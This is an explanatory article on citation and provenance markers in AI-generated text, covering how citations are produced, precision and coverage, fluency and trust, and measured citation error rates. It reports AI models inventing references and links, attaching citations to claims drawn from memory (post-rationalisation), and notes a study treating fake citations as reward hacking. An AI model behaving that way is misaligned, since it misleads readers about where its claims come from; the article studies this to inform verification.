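# Source markers in AI-generated text: do they enable verification, and what do they cost the reader?

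## What are provenance and citation markers, and how do they get into the text?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting one word fragment at a time from patterns in their training data. The resulting text usually reads well whether or not it is true, and a sentence alone doesn't show where its content came from. Many AI systems therefore add provenance markers, which are signs in or beside the text, such as small numbers, links, quotations or labels, that show where a statement comes from. Most provenance markers are citations, which point to a named source that the reader can open. An origin label indicates only whether the system retrieved the statement, recalled it from training or inferred it, without naming a source.

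Markers are supposed to help readers catch fabrications and unsupported claims. A fabrication is a statement or source that the system made up and presented as real. An unsupported claim is a statement that its cited source does not support, though it may still be true.

### One answer, five markers

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, illustrate a cited answer with a question about the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. The moon is Ganymede, the diameter is 5,268 km, and one page that gives the figure belongs to Cool Cosmos, a Caltech website. A system could mark the answer in any of these ways:

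| Marker | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Numbered citation | Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, has a diameter of 5,268 km.¹ (The number opens the Cool Cosmos page.) |
| Named link | According to Cool Cosmos, Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, has a diameter of 5,268 km. (The site's name is the link.) |
| Direct quotation | Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, "has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)", according to Cool Cosmos. |
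| Highlighted source passage | Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, has a diameter of 5,268 km. (The Cool Cosmos page opens alongside, with the sentence about the diameter shaded.) |
| Origin label | Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, has a diameter of 5,268 km. (Retrieved) |

With the number or the link, the reader still has to find the right line on the page. The highlight does that part for them. A quotation goes further, because a program can compare it with the page letter by letter, and the reader then only has to make sure that nobody has torn it out of context. (Between quotation and free rewriting lie several grades of paraphrase, and a number can sit in the line, in the margin or behind a click.)

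Researchers have mostly studied numbered markers. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text generation with evidence, 62% of which place citations directly after the claim. It lists six citation styles, none of which is the origin label. The cited evidence also tends to be long, with 43% of the studies citing whole documents, 40% citing paragraphs and 12% citing single sentences.

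Unlike these markers, a "made with AI" label or a watermark indicates who or what wrote the text. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector can pick up later. People also discuss both as provenance, which invites confusion, because neither shows whether a claim is correct. An AI answer that wrongly gave Ganymede's size as 9,000 km could carry a valid watermark, and a person could type the correct figure with a good citation and no watermark.

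### What it means for a source to support a statement

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed the test that most later work uses. A statement *s*, read at a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The definition includes the time because the meaning of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is read.

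In their running example, a chatbot has named Harrison's first solo album and is then asked how old he was when it came out. It answers, "he was 25 years old." A judge can't check that sentence without knowing who "he" is, so the judge first expands it into a full sentence about Harrison and the release of *Wonderwall Music*. The source paragraph gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but the sentence passes because anyone can work it out by subtraction.

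It is less clear how much a judge may add from general knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, paired with the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the judge has to know that those three films make up the trilogy, so two careful people could disagree about whether the passage supports the statement.

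The test is also designed not to check whether a claim is true. If the paragraph gave the wrong birth year, a wrong age calculated from it would pass. Someone has to judge the quality of the source separately.

### How a citation gets made

The simplest method is to ask the model for references and have it write them from memory, without a search. The model produces an author, a title and a web address the way it produces all its text, by predicting what plausibly comes next. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that models without a search component, including early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors. A citation produced this way may be good, but nothing guarantees that it is, or even that the source exists.

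Post-hoc citation looks for sources after the text is written. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does this. In an example from the program's instructions, the draft contains the claim that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. A language model turns the draft into questions, including how often nostrils switch. The program sends each question to Google Search, takes five web pages, splits them into windows of four sentences and keeps the best match. The model compares that passage with the draft. The interval in the passage is about two hours, so the model changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest unchanged. The program then attaches up to five passages to the text as evidence.

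When a system adds citations after writing an answer, the cited page exists, since a search engine returned it. A language model checks whether the page supports the sentence, and it can get this wrong. The system didn't use the page to write the answer, except for the words it changed in the editing step. The Gemini app's "Double-check response" feature, which Worledge and colleagues tested in 2024, is a deployed example of this method.

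Most research systems search before they write. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches passages, the program numbers them and adds them to the model's instructions, and the model cites the numbers as it writes. Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of the approaches that use outside evidence search first. The passages are real, but the model still generates its text and citation numbers word by word, so it may depart from the passages or cite the wrong one.

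Source-first generation tightens this up by tying each sentence to its passages before the sentence exists. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, split the work into three steps:

1. The model copies out the stretches of the source documents that bear on the question. In the version that works by instructions alone, a program then looks for each stretch in the documents and throws away any that it cannot find.
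2. The model sorts the stretches into ordered groups, one group for each future sentence.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time. In symbols, it looks for the sentence *s*ᵢ₊₁ that maximises *p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁…*s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁), where *C*ᵢ₊₁ is the next group of passages and *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ are the sentences so far. The group then serves as the sentence's citation.

Source-first generation guarantees that the cited passages exist and that the system chose them as the basis for the sentence, but the model can still add details they don't contain. On long answers to questions, an automatic checker found support for 89.3% of sentences from the best version of this method, against 49.8% when the same model cited as it wrote. On summaries of several documents, citing while writing did better, with 88.7% against 79.5%. That comparison is a bit unfair to the source-first method, which cited about 93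 word fragments per sentence, against about 844 for the other method. A longer passage is more likely to contain support for the sentence.

Whether a system searches before or after writing can affect how often its citations support the text. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders using that year's ChatGPT. When the model was given five passages before answering, the paper's checker found full support for about 74% of its sentences. When the model answered from memory and a program then cited the closest passage for each sentence, the figure was about 27%. The answers were almost equally correct in both cases, so the program often failed to find a supporting passage for facts the model had stated correctly.

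*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for adding citations after writing. In its tests, mostly on a small open model, human judges found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. The findings probably differ because the 2023 program simply attached the nearest passage, while some of the later methods search repeatedly and verify what they attach. The paper also found that adding retrieval helped more than anything else, whether citations were added during or after writing.

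### Supporting a statement and helping to produce it

A reader who sees a citation is likely to assume that the cited page supports the sentence and that the system got the sentence from that page, but either can be true without the other. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports the statement and contributive if it helped produce the statement.

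Suppose a model gives the diameter of the Moon as 3,475 km. A NASA fact sheet with that figure corroborates the answer, whichever model gave it and whether or not the fact sheet was in its training data. Whether a document contributed to the answer depends on how the model was trained. To find out, one would have to retrain the model without that document and repeat the question. The document contributed if the content of the answer changed, for example to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if only the units changed, for example to "3,475,000 meters".

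The same gap exists when the system cites passages it has just retrieved. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin, and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced it from its training data and then picked a document that agreed. The text is identical either way. They call the second case post-rationalisation, and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57% of citations.

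Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models took their claims from the retrieved passages or from memory. They chose a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value instead of giving the false one, it had answered from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation.

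These were open models of at most about 14 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the largest systems. The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model, the share of answers counted as ignoring the source was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Some of those answers are therefore sensible refusals to repeat an absurd date.

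A reader who opens the Cool Cosmos page and finds 5,268 km has confirmed the figure, however the model produced it. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim that it merely agrees with and did not produce, but that seems too strong. The reader does lose the assurance that the system consulted the evidence before answering, and that a page with a different figure would have changed the answer.

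Origin labels are harder to check, because "retrieved" is only a claim about what contributed to the text, and the reader has no page to open. Software can't yet reliably check them either. The best of the ten detection methods that Abbas's team compared averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team used their own detector to flag claims the model had made from memory, more than half of the flags were wrong.

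### Precision and coverage

Citation precision and citation coverage measure how well the citations in an answer support its text. Precision is the share of citations whose source supports the text they are attached to. Coverage is the share of factual sentences whose citations fully support them. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines both measures for human judges applying the "according to" test, and calls coverage "citation recall".

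Take an invented answer about an invented lighthouse, with four factual sentences and five citations, A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| The Marrow Point lighthouse opened in 1874. (A) | A: the opening year, 1874 | Yes |
| It is 31 metres high and its light reaches 20 nautical miles. (B, C) | B: the height; C: the reach of the light | Yes, jointly |
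| Its last keeper left in 1968. (D) | D: the keeper's departure in 1968 | Yes |
| Storms have damaged it twice since then. (E) | E: a description of the lighthouse, without storms | No |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so coverage is 75%. Four of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 80%. Pages B and C each cover only half of the second sentence, but both count under the rule that Liu and colleagues adopted, because together they support all of it and neither does so alone.

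Precision and coverage can change independently. Deleting citation E would raise precision to 100% but leave coverage at 75%, and the reader would be no better off. A system could also cite a huge number of sources after every sentence, which would greatly raise coverage but sharply lower precision. A milder form of this trade-off occurs in practice. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2025)* compares the citations that a large Llama model wrote into its own answers with those that a small add-on attached to the same answers afterwards. The add-on raised precision from 58.1% to 65.9% and lowered coverage from 61.4% to 54.8%.

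Published figures need some care because the terms are not standardized. Saxena and colleagues, for instance, use "coverage" to mean the share of a reference list of correct citations that appears in the answer. Many papers also replace human judges with a program that estimates whether one text follows from another.

Like the test they are based on, both measures don't depend on whether a sentence is true. Storms may well have damaged the lighthouse twice, but the fourth sentence would still count against coverage. If page D had the wrong year for the keeper's departure, the third sentence would be false, but both scores would stay the same.

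## Why should marked sources weaken trust in text that merely reads well?

Precision and coverage describe how well citations fit a text. Whether markers are worth having also depends on what they do to the reader, who should stop treating good prose as evidence once there is better evidence on the page. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, make most of the case for this and then test part of it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

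1. Readers take ease of reading as a sign that a text is true.
2. Polished prose used to cost its author skill and time, so it carried some information about competence.
3. Language models make polished prose almost free, so it no longer carries that information.
4. A marker adds something that good prose lacks, namely a claim about a source that someone can check.
5. Once true statements usually carry markers, a statement without one deserves less trust.

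The premise about ease of reading is psychological. The two about the effort needed to write polished text are economic, and the two about markers depend on somebody checking, or at least on the risk of it. The economic premises have the most direct evidence, because researchers could compare real writing produced with and without language models. The psychological evidence comes mostly from people rating trivia.

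### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person reads and understands something. *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports a direct test of whether it affects belief. In the experiment, 229 students judged whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. The students judged the more visible statements true more often, although a statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true.

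That result now looks less certain. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two experiments with high and low colour contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but they didn't rate them as truer. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their data with the published studies, the effect of contrast on truth ratings seemed less robust than psychologists had thought.

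There is much more evidence on repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure trivia claims and later rate a second list in which some of the claims return. They tend to rate the returning claims as truer. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled the experiments available at the time. Their effect size was *d* = 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. (*d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, so 0.5 means half a standard deviation.)

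Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, repeated the analysis with 182 studies and 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37. So people do rely on familiarity, but only a little. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

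These studies are only distant evidence about AI prose. Most of them use trivia statements, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. A repeated sentence is easy to read because the reader has seen it before, whereas a well-written paragraph is easy to read because of its wording and order. Psychologists also disagree about whether ease of reading is what makes repeated statements seem truer. Ye and colleagues describe a rival account in which repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, and people judge its truth by how coherent those links are. If that account is right, we can learn little from the repetition experiments about text that is well written but new to the reader.

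Readers have some reason to treat ease of reading as a cue to truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give the usual explanation that the two often go together in daily life, so people learn to use one as a sign of the other. A coherent argument, for example, is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may well deserve more belief. But according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice the ease more readily than its cause. *The Trajectory of Truth* adds that they may correct for the ease properly when its cause is obvious. Someone who knows that a chatbot writes everything smoothly might therefore discount the smoothness even without markers.

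Some of Ye and colleagues' findings do favour marking individual statements. General warnings that some of the material might be false made no reliable difference. Cues that particular statements were false reversed the effect, to −0.18, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Asking people to judge truth on first reading reduced the effect to 0.10, compared with 0.47 when they only read or listened. By analogy, a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes is probably less effective than something that makes the reader assess a particular sentence.

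A citation, however, is closer to a cue that a statement is true than to a warning that it is false. In the same analysis, cues that a statement was true went with a larger repetition effect, 0.70 against 0.43 without any cue, though the difference didn't survive one of the sensitivity checks. Readers can also rely on a source instead of ease of reading without checking that source. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants saw whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Some statements also came with pictures that proved nothing but should have made the statements easier to process. Participants went entirely by the source and ignored the pictures. A marker can therefore compete with fluency, but these participants were relying on a description of the source, and a reader who treats a citation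 the same way is still using a shortcut instead of checking the source.

### What polish used to tell the reader

The economic premises are based on a theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. Suppose being believed is worth *B* to a writer, and the effort of producing a polished text is *c*₁ for someone who knows the subject and *c*₂ for someone who doesn't. If *c*₁ < *B* < *c*₂, only the knowledgeable writer finds polish worth the effort, so a reader can use it to tell the two apart, which economists call a separating equilibrium. A language model lowers *c*₂ below *B*. Both writers then polish their texts, which gives a pooling equilibrium, and the reader learns nothing from the polish. In practice the separation was never perfect, because fluent frauds existed long before ChatGPT, but the premises need only a decent correlation between polish and competence,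 which language models then weaken.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found roughly this pattern on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for one-off jobs. They studied coding jobs and used a language model to measure how closely each application fitted the job posting. Before language models spread, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for tailored applications, because tailoring went with time spent on the application, and that effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully.

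After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted success. In applications written with the site's own AI tool, more closely tailored text was associated with less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market with written applications that carried no information. In that simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

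Zhang and colleagues describe a "Fluency Trap", in which people go on trusting fluent text as if it were still hard to produce. Hiring data from Freelancer.com support the claim that polish has become easy to produce, but count against the idea that readers never adjust to it. Employers' willingness to pay for tailored applications fell sharply once these became easy to produce. But these employers had money at stake and could see how a job turned out. Someone who asks a chatbot about the history of silk usually gets no such feedback, so the trap may well exist for such readers.

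Scientific papers show a similar loss of information. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, using a statistical detector on the abstracts to identify papers probably written with AI help. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without such help, but with a lower chance among the AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference in 2024 showed the same reversal. The data end in June 2024, the detector makes mistakes, and the study can't establish cause, since weaker researchers may have been quicker to use the tools.

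"Complex" in that study means longer sentences and longer words, which make text harder to read. Galdin and Silbert measured how well an application fits a job, and the psychological premise concerns text that is easy to read. "Polish" in the argument can mean any of these three properties, but evidence that one has lost its value doesn't automatically apply to the others. The general mechanism probably does apply to all three, because a language model can produce plain, ornate or carefully tailored prose with almost equal ease.

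### A claim that someone can check

A citation alone is not the sign of effort that good prose used to be, because a model can invent a reference as easily as a sentence. But readers can look up a reference and see whether the source exists, which gives them a way to check the text that fluent writing doesn't provide.

The risk in faking a marker therefore comes from the chance of getting caught. If a publisher gains *B* from readers' trust and loses *L* when someone exposes a fake source, inventing a citation benefits the publisher as long as *B* > *qL*, where *q* is the probability that anyone checks. A few persistent readers, or a reliable program, could keep *q* high enough to deter fakes. When *q* is near zero, though, a citation number only makes the text look more polished. An individual reader who opens the source benefits whatever the publisher's incentives are.

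The premise about missing markers also holds only if a system leaves false statements unmarked much more often than true ones. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 statements are false, and the system leaves 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones unmarked. That gives 60 false and 90 true statements without a marker, so an unmarked statement has a 40% chance of being false, against 10% for the whole set. If the system instead leaves half of the true statements unmarked, there are 60 false and 450 true ones without a marker, and the chance drops to about 12%. A missing marker is then almost no evidence that a statement is false. Missing markers are also of little use when a system cites indiscriminately, because hardly any statements are left unmarked. Four of the models that Abbas and colleagues tested came close to this, since they added citations even to most of the claims they had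 drawn from memory.

True statements can lack a source for innocent reasons too. Zhang and colleagues mention breaking news, new scientific hypotheses, oral histories and knowledge in languages with little presence online. They worry that readers will take "unverified" to mean "untrue", a mistake the markers would introduce.

Markers are also limited in what they can cover. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) observes that a text with an excellent citation display may still not show how counterexamples, or the inferences connecting its points, affected its judgment. Suppose an essay gives five correct, well-cited facts about a war, then draws a conclusion about its cause that they don't support. A reader could check every marker and still be misled about the cause.

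### An experiment with three displays

Zhang and colleagues recruited 81 fluent English speakers online, excluding people who reported expert knowledge of the topics. The three topics were the history of silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Each had a true summary and a fabricated one of similar length, tone and scholarly style. The false silk summary mentions an emperor of a non-existent "Hua Dynasty", and another fabrication mentions a made-up molecule called "Theanine-B". Each participant read three summaries, one on each topic and each in a different display, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

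One display had no signal, another had a "made with AI" banner, and the third had a panel beside the text that showed how many claims had evidence behind them. For a true text, the panel read "high / verified", with 5 of 5 claims verified and a short list of sources such as *Nature Physics*. It showed no verified claims for a fabricated text. The text column was the same width in all three displays so that layout wouldn't affect the ratings.

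| Display | Fabricated texts (topics) | True texts (topics) | True minus fabricated | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum) | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | +1.66 | 0.68 |
| "Claims verified" panel | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum) | +4.15 | 1.82 |

Without a signal, the fabricated texts scored slightly higher than the true ones, though the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43). With the panel, the true texts scored more than four points higher. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a true text would be higher than one of a fabricated text about 90% of the time with the panel, 68% with the banner and 44% with no signal.

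In each of the three displays in the table, the true and fabricated texts were about different topics, which could have affected how believable readers found them. With no signal, for example, the comparison is between invented texts about silk and matcha and a true text about quantum computing, which may simply sound less believable to a layperson. Zhang and colleagues warn that the fabricated text with the panel was always the one about matcha, and call for a repeat in which every topic appears in every condition. Topic alone would hardly produce a gap of four points, but it could easily produce or hide a gap of half a point. The panel's effect is therefore fairly reliable, while the finding that unaided readers can't tell truth from fabrication is much less so.

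That finding is also the one that should show readers trusting text because it is fluent, but all the texts in the experiment were polished, so fluency didn't vary. A person who knows nothing about silk and sees nothing on the page to help them judge might rate any summary about a 6. One participant did report judging by "how the text was worded and flowed", and another mentioned good writing, which fits the theory. A proper test would also need a clumsy version of each text.

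True texts with the banner scored higher than true texts with no signal (6.70 to 5.78), though the topics differ again. These scores don't show the "transparency penalty" that Zhang and colleagues attribute to such labels, in which readers mark down accurate text once they learn that AI wrote it. Earlier experiments with news headlines did find this penalty. True texts with the panel still scored higher than those with the banner, 8.08 to 6.70 (*p* = 0.039).

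The panel was also always right, which matters more for the case for citations. The researchers set it by hand to match each text because they wanted to know whether people would use a correct signal. Anyone who believed it got the answer without opening a source, and nobody saw a fabrication with a full panel or a true text with an empty one. Each participant also saw the panel only once, so they couldn't learn whether to trust it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what the display can do.

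The panel also appeared beside the text and showed one verdict on all of it, whereas a numbered citation inside a sentence leaves the reader to decide whether the source supports the words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will follow a summary of someone else's checking, but only indirect evidence about inline markers.

### The score behind the panel

Outside the laboratory, a program would have to fill in the panel. Zhang and colleagues built one, which scores an answer in four steps:

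1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims. The program searches the web for each claim and takes the top three results.
2. Each result receives a weight *w*, which is the site's reputation multiplied by the cube of a match ratio. Reputation is 1 for sites such as government pages, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit and Quora, and 0.5 for the rest. The match ratio is the share of the claim's capitalised keywords that appear in the search result.
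3. The program adds up the weights for each claim and combines the claims into a figure between 0 and 1.
4. It has the model answer the same question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict one another.

The score is *D* = (1 − *P*) · tanh(⅕ Σ (Σ *w*)^1.2), where the inner sum runs over the sources for one claim and the outer sum over the claims. *P* is the share of answer pairs that conflict. If one of five answers contradicts the other four, 4 of the 10 pairs conflict and the score falls by 40%.

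The team tried the score on 200 answers from a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. Of the questions, 150 came from a set designed to invite popular misconceptions and 50 concerned recent events. A larger model judged 41 of the answers false. The team measured success by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a better score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

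The full score reached an AUC of 0.535, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.64, so it may be no better than chance. The evidence part alone scored 0.47. The panel in the experiment was always correct, which is equivalent to an AUC of 1. Readers who placed the same trust in a panel driven by this program would often have trusted the wrong texts.

The formula helps to explain the poor result. Suppose an answer claims that Jupiter's moon Ganymede has a diameter of 9,000 km. The capitalised keywords are "Jupiter" and "Ganymede", and the program ignores the number, so the false claim would get full marks from a NASA page that gives the correct diameter of 5,268 km. Although the name "Provenance Density" suggests a ratio, the score also adds up evidence without dividing by the number of claims. Five well-supported claims therefore score the same whether they stand alone or next to five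 invented ones.

Length may also have distorted the results. Answers to the misconception questions averaged 0.79, and answers about recent events averaged 0.64. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the score reflects how settled a subject is. But the misconception answers were also longer, averaging 98 words against 54, and longer answers contain more claims to add up. The misconception answers were judged false more often, 38 of 150 against 3 of 50, although the judging model had no reference answers for the recent questions and had to rely on memory.

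Comparing repeated answers worked best, with an AUC of 0.60 overall and 0.92 on recent events, but the recent-events figure is based on only three false answers, far too few to support a strong conclusion. The method can't catch an error that the model makes every time. It also uses no sources, so even when it works, the reader has no source to check.

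## How often does the cited source support the sentence?

Real citations are often wrong, unlike the marker in the panel experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which was always right. Some kinds of error are easier to notice than others.

### Five ways a citation can fail

The cited source may not exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, mention a published paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A program, or a person with no knowledge of surgery, can catch these just by searching for the titles.

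A real source may contain nothing that supports the sentence citing it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI-written answer told her to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Checkers can stop reading once they find support, but they have to read every cited page to be sure there is none.

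Partial support is even harder to detect. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's description of SimpleQA, a set of test questions for language models, as covering "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and most of the description is right, but SimpleQA was designed to use questions whose answers don't change over time. To notice the error, a checker has to compare each claim in the sentence with the source, and the claims that match make the wrong one more believable.

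Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check a little over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The checking took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The team's automatic judge agreed with the postgraduates 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was real, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the content. In long AI-written reports, readers may not even know which source to check. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) warns its human judges that the citation for a sentence may be in an earlier paragraph, and that sources are numbered separately in each of the research notes behind a report.

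A source can also support the sentence and still be wrong. Suppose a chatbot cites the surgery paper for a statement that the paper bases on one of its 18 invented references. The paper is real and contains the statement, so reading it won't reveal the problem. The person checking needs a second, independent source, or enough expertise to be suspicious.

The last failure is a citation that supports the sentence even though the model didn't rely on it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary. A reader couldn't have known from the first answer how easily the citation would change,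 because finding out requires altering the sources and asking again.

### Invented references

Models that write references from memory invent some of them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces the measurements back to Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 had made up 18%.

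Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference without searching the web. They counted a response as fabricated if the title it gave matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. By this measure, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses were fabricated, as were 35.3% of the responses from the five models released in 2026.

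Models may have improved since 2023 despite these results, because the 26 tested include some very small ones and the task was probably harder. A model writing its own review can stick to papers it can cite accurately, whereas these models had to supply a missing reference in someone else's text. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a known fabrication, so there may not always have been an obvious real paper to find.

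Even references to real papers contained many errors. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the list of authors was correct only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, usually the first author was right and the model had invented the others. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses.

Fabrication rates differ between models partly because some models decline more requests than others. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it refused 52.1% of the requests. Among the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also reports that models fabricated less on every type of question in the study when the instructions allowed them to abstain.

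In that paper, legal citations were uncheckable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones. Uncheckable citations didn't count as fabricated, so the fabrication rate for law, about 18% under neutral instructions, is low partly because the researchers couldn't look up some of the citations.

Web search gets rid of most invented sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten systems, most of them from 2024 and 2025, produced with search switched on. They counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were invented. Up to 6.6% more were dead links to pages that had once existed. They call their estimates of invention lower bounds, but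 a dead link to a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented, which pushes the figures up.

They also found more invented links from research agents, which search many times and write long reports, than from models that simply search and answer (10.7% against 4.8%). I wouldn't read much into the category, though.

The gap comes almost entirely from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower share than most of the simpler systems. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

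Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of a different skill, whether search tools can identify where a text came from. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original in the first three results. Over 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. The tools seldom declined to answer, and they sometimes made up links or cited copies of the article on other sites.

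The Tow Center tested whether tools could identify the original article, so its 60% figure isn't the share of citations in AI answers that fail to support their sentences. A tool could fail the test by naming a site that had republished the article, even though the copy would support a claim just as well. It could also identify every article correctly and still misreport what they say. The test matters more to publishers who want credit for their work and to readers who want to know who originally reported something.

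### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They had another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into separate factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. The model then gave each claim one of five labels:

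| Label | Claim in an overview | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars are due to end around 10:30 p.m. | That end time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length of the show | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director | 2024 on one page, 2023 on another | 1.4% |
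| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues treat the last three labels as unsupported. Together they cover 11.0% of 98,020 claims, or about one in nine.

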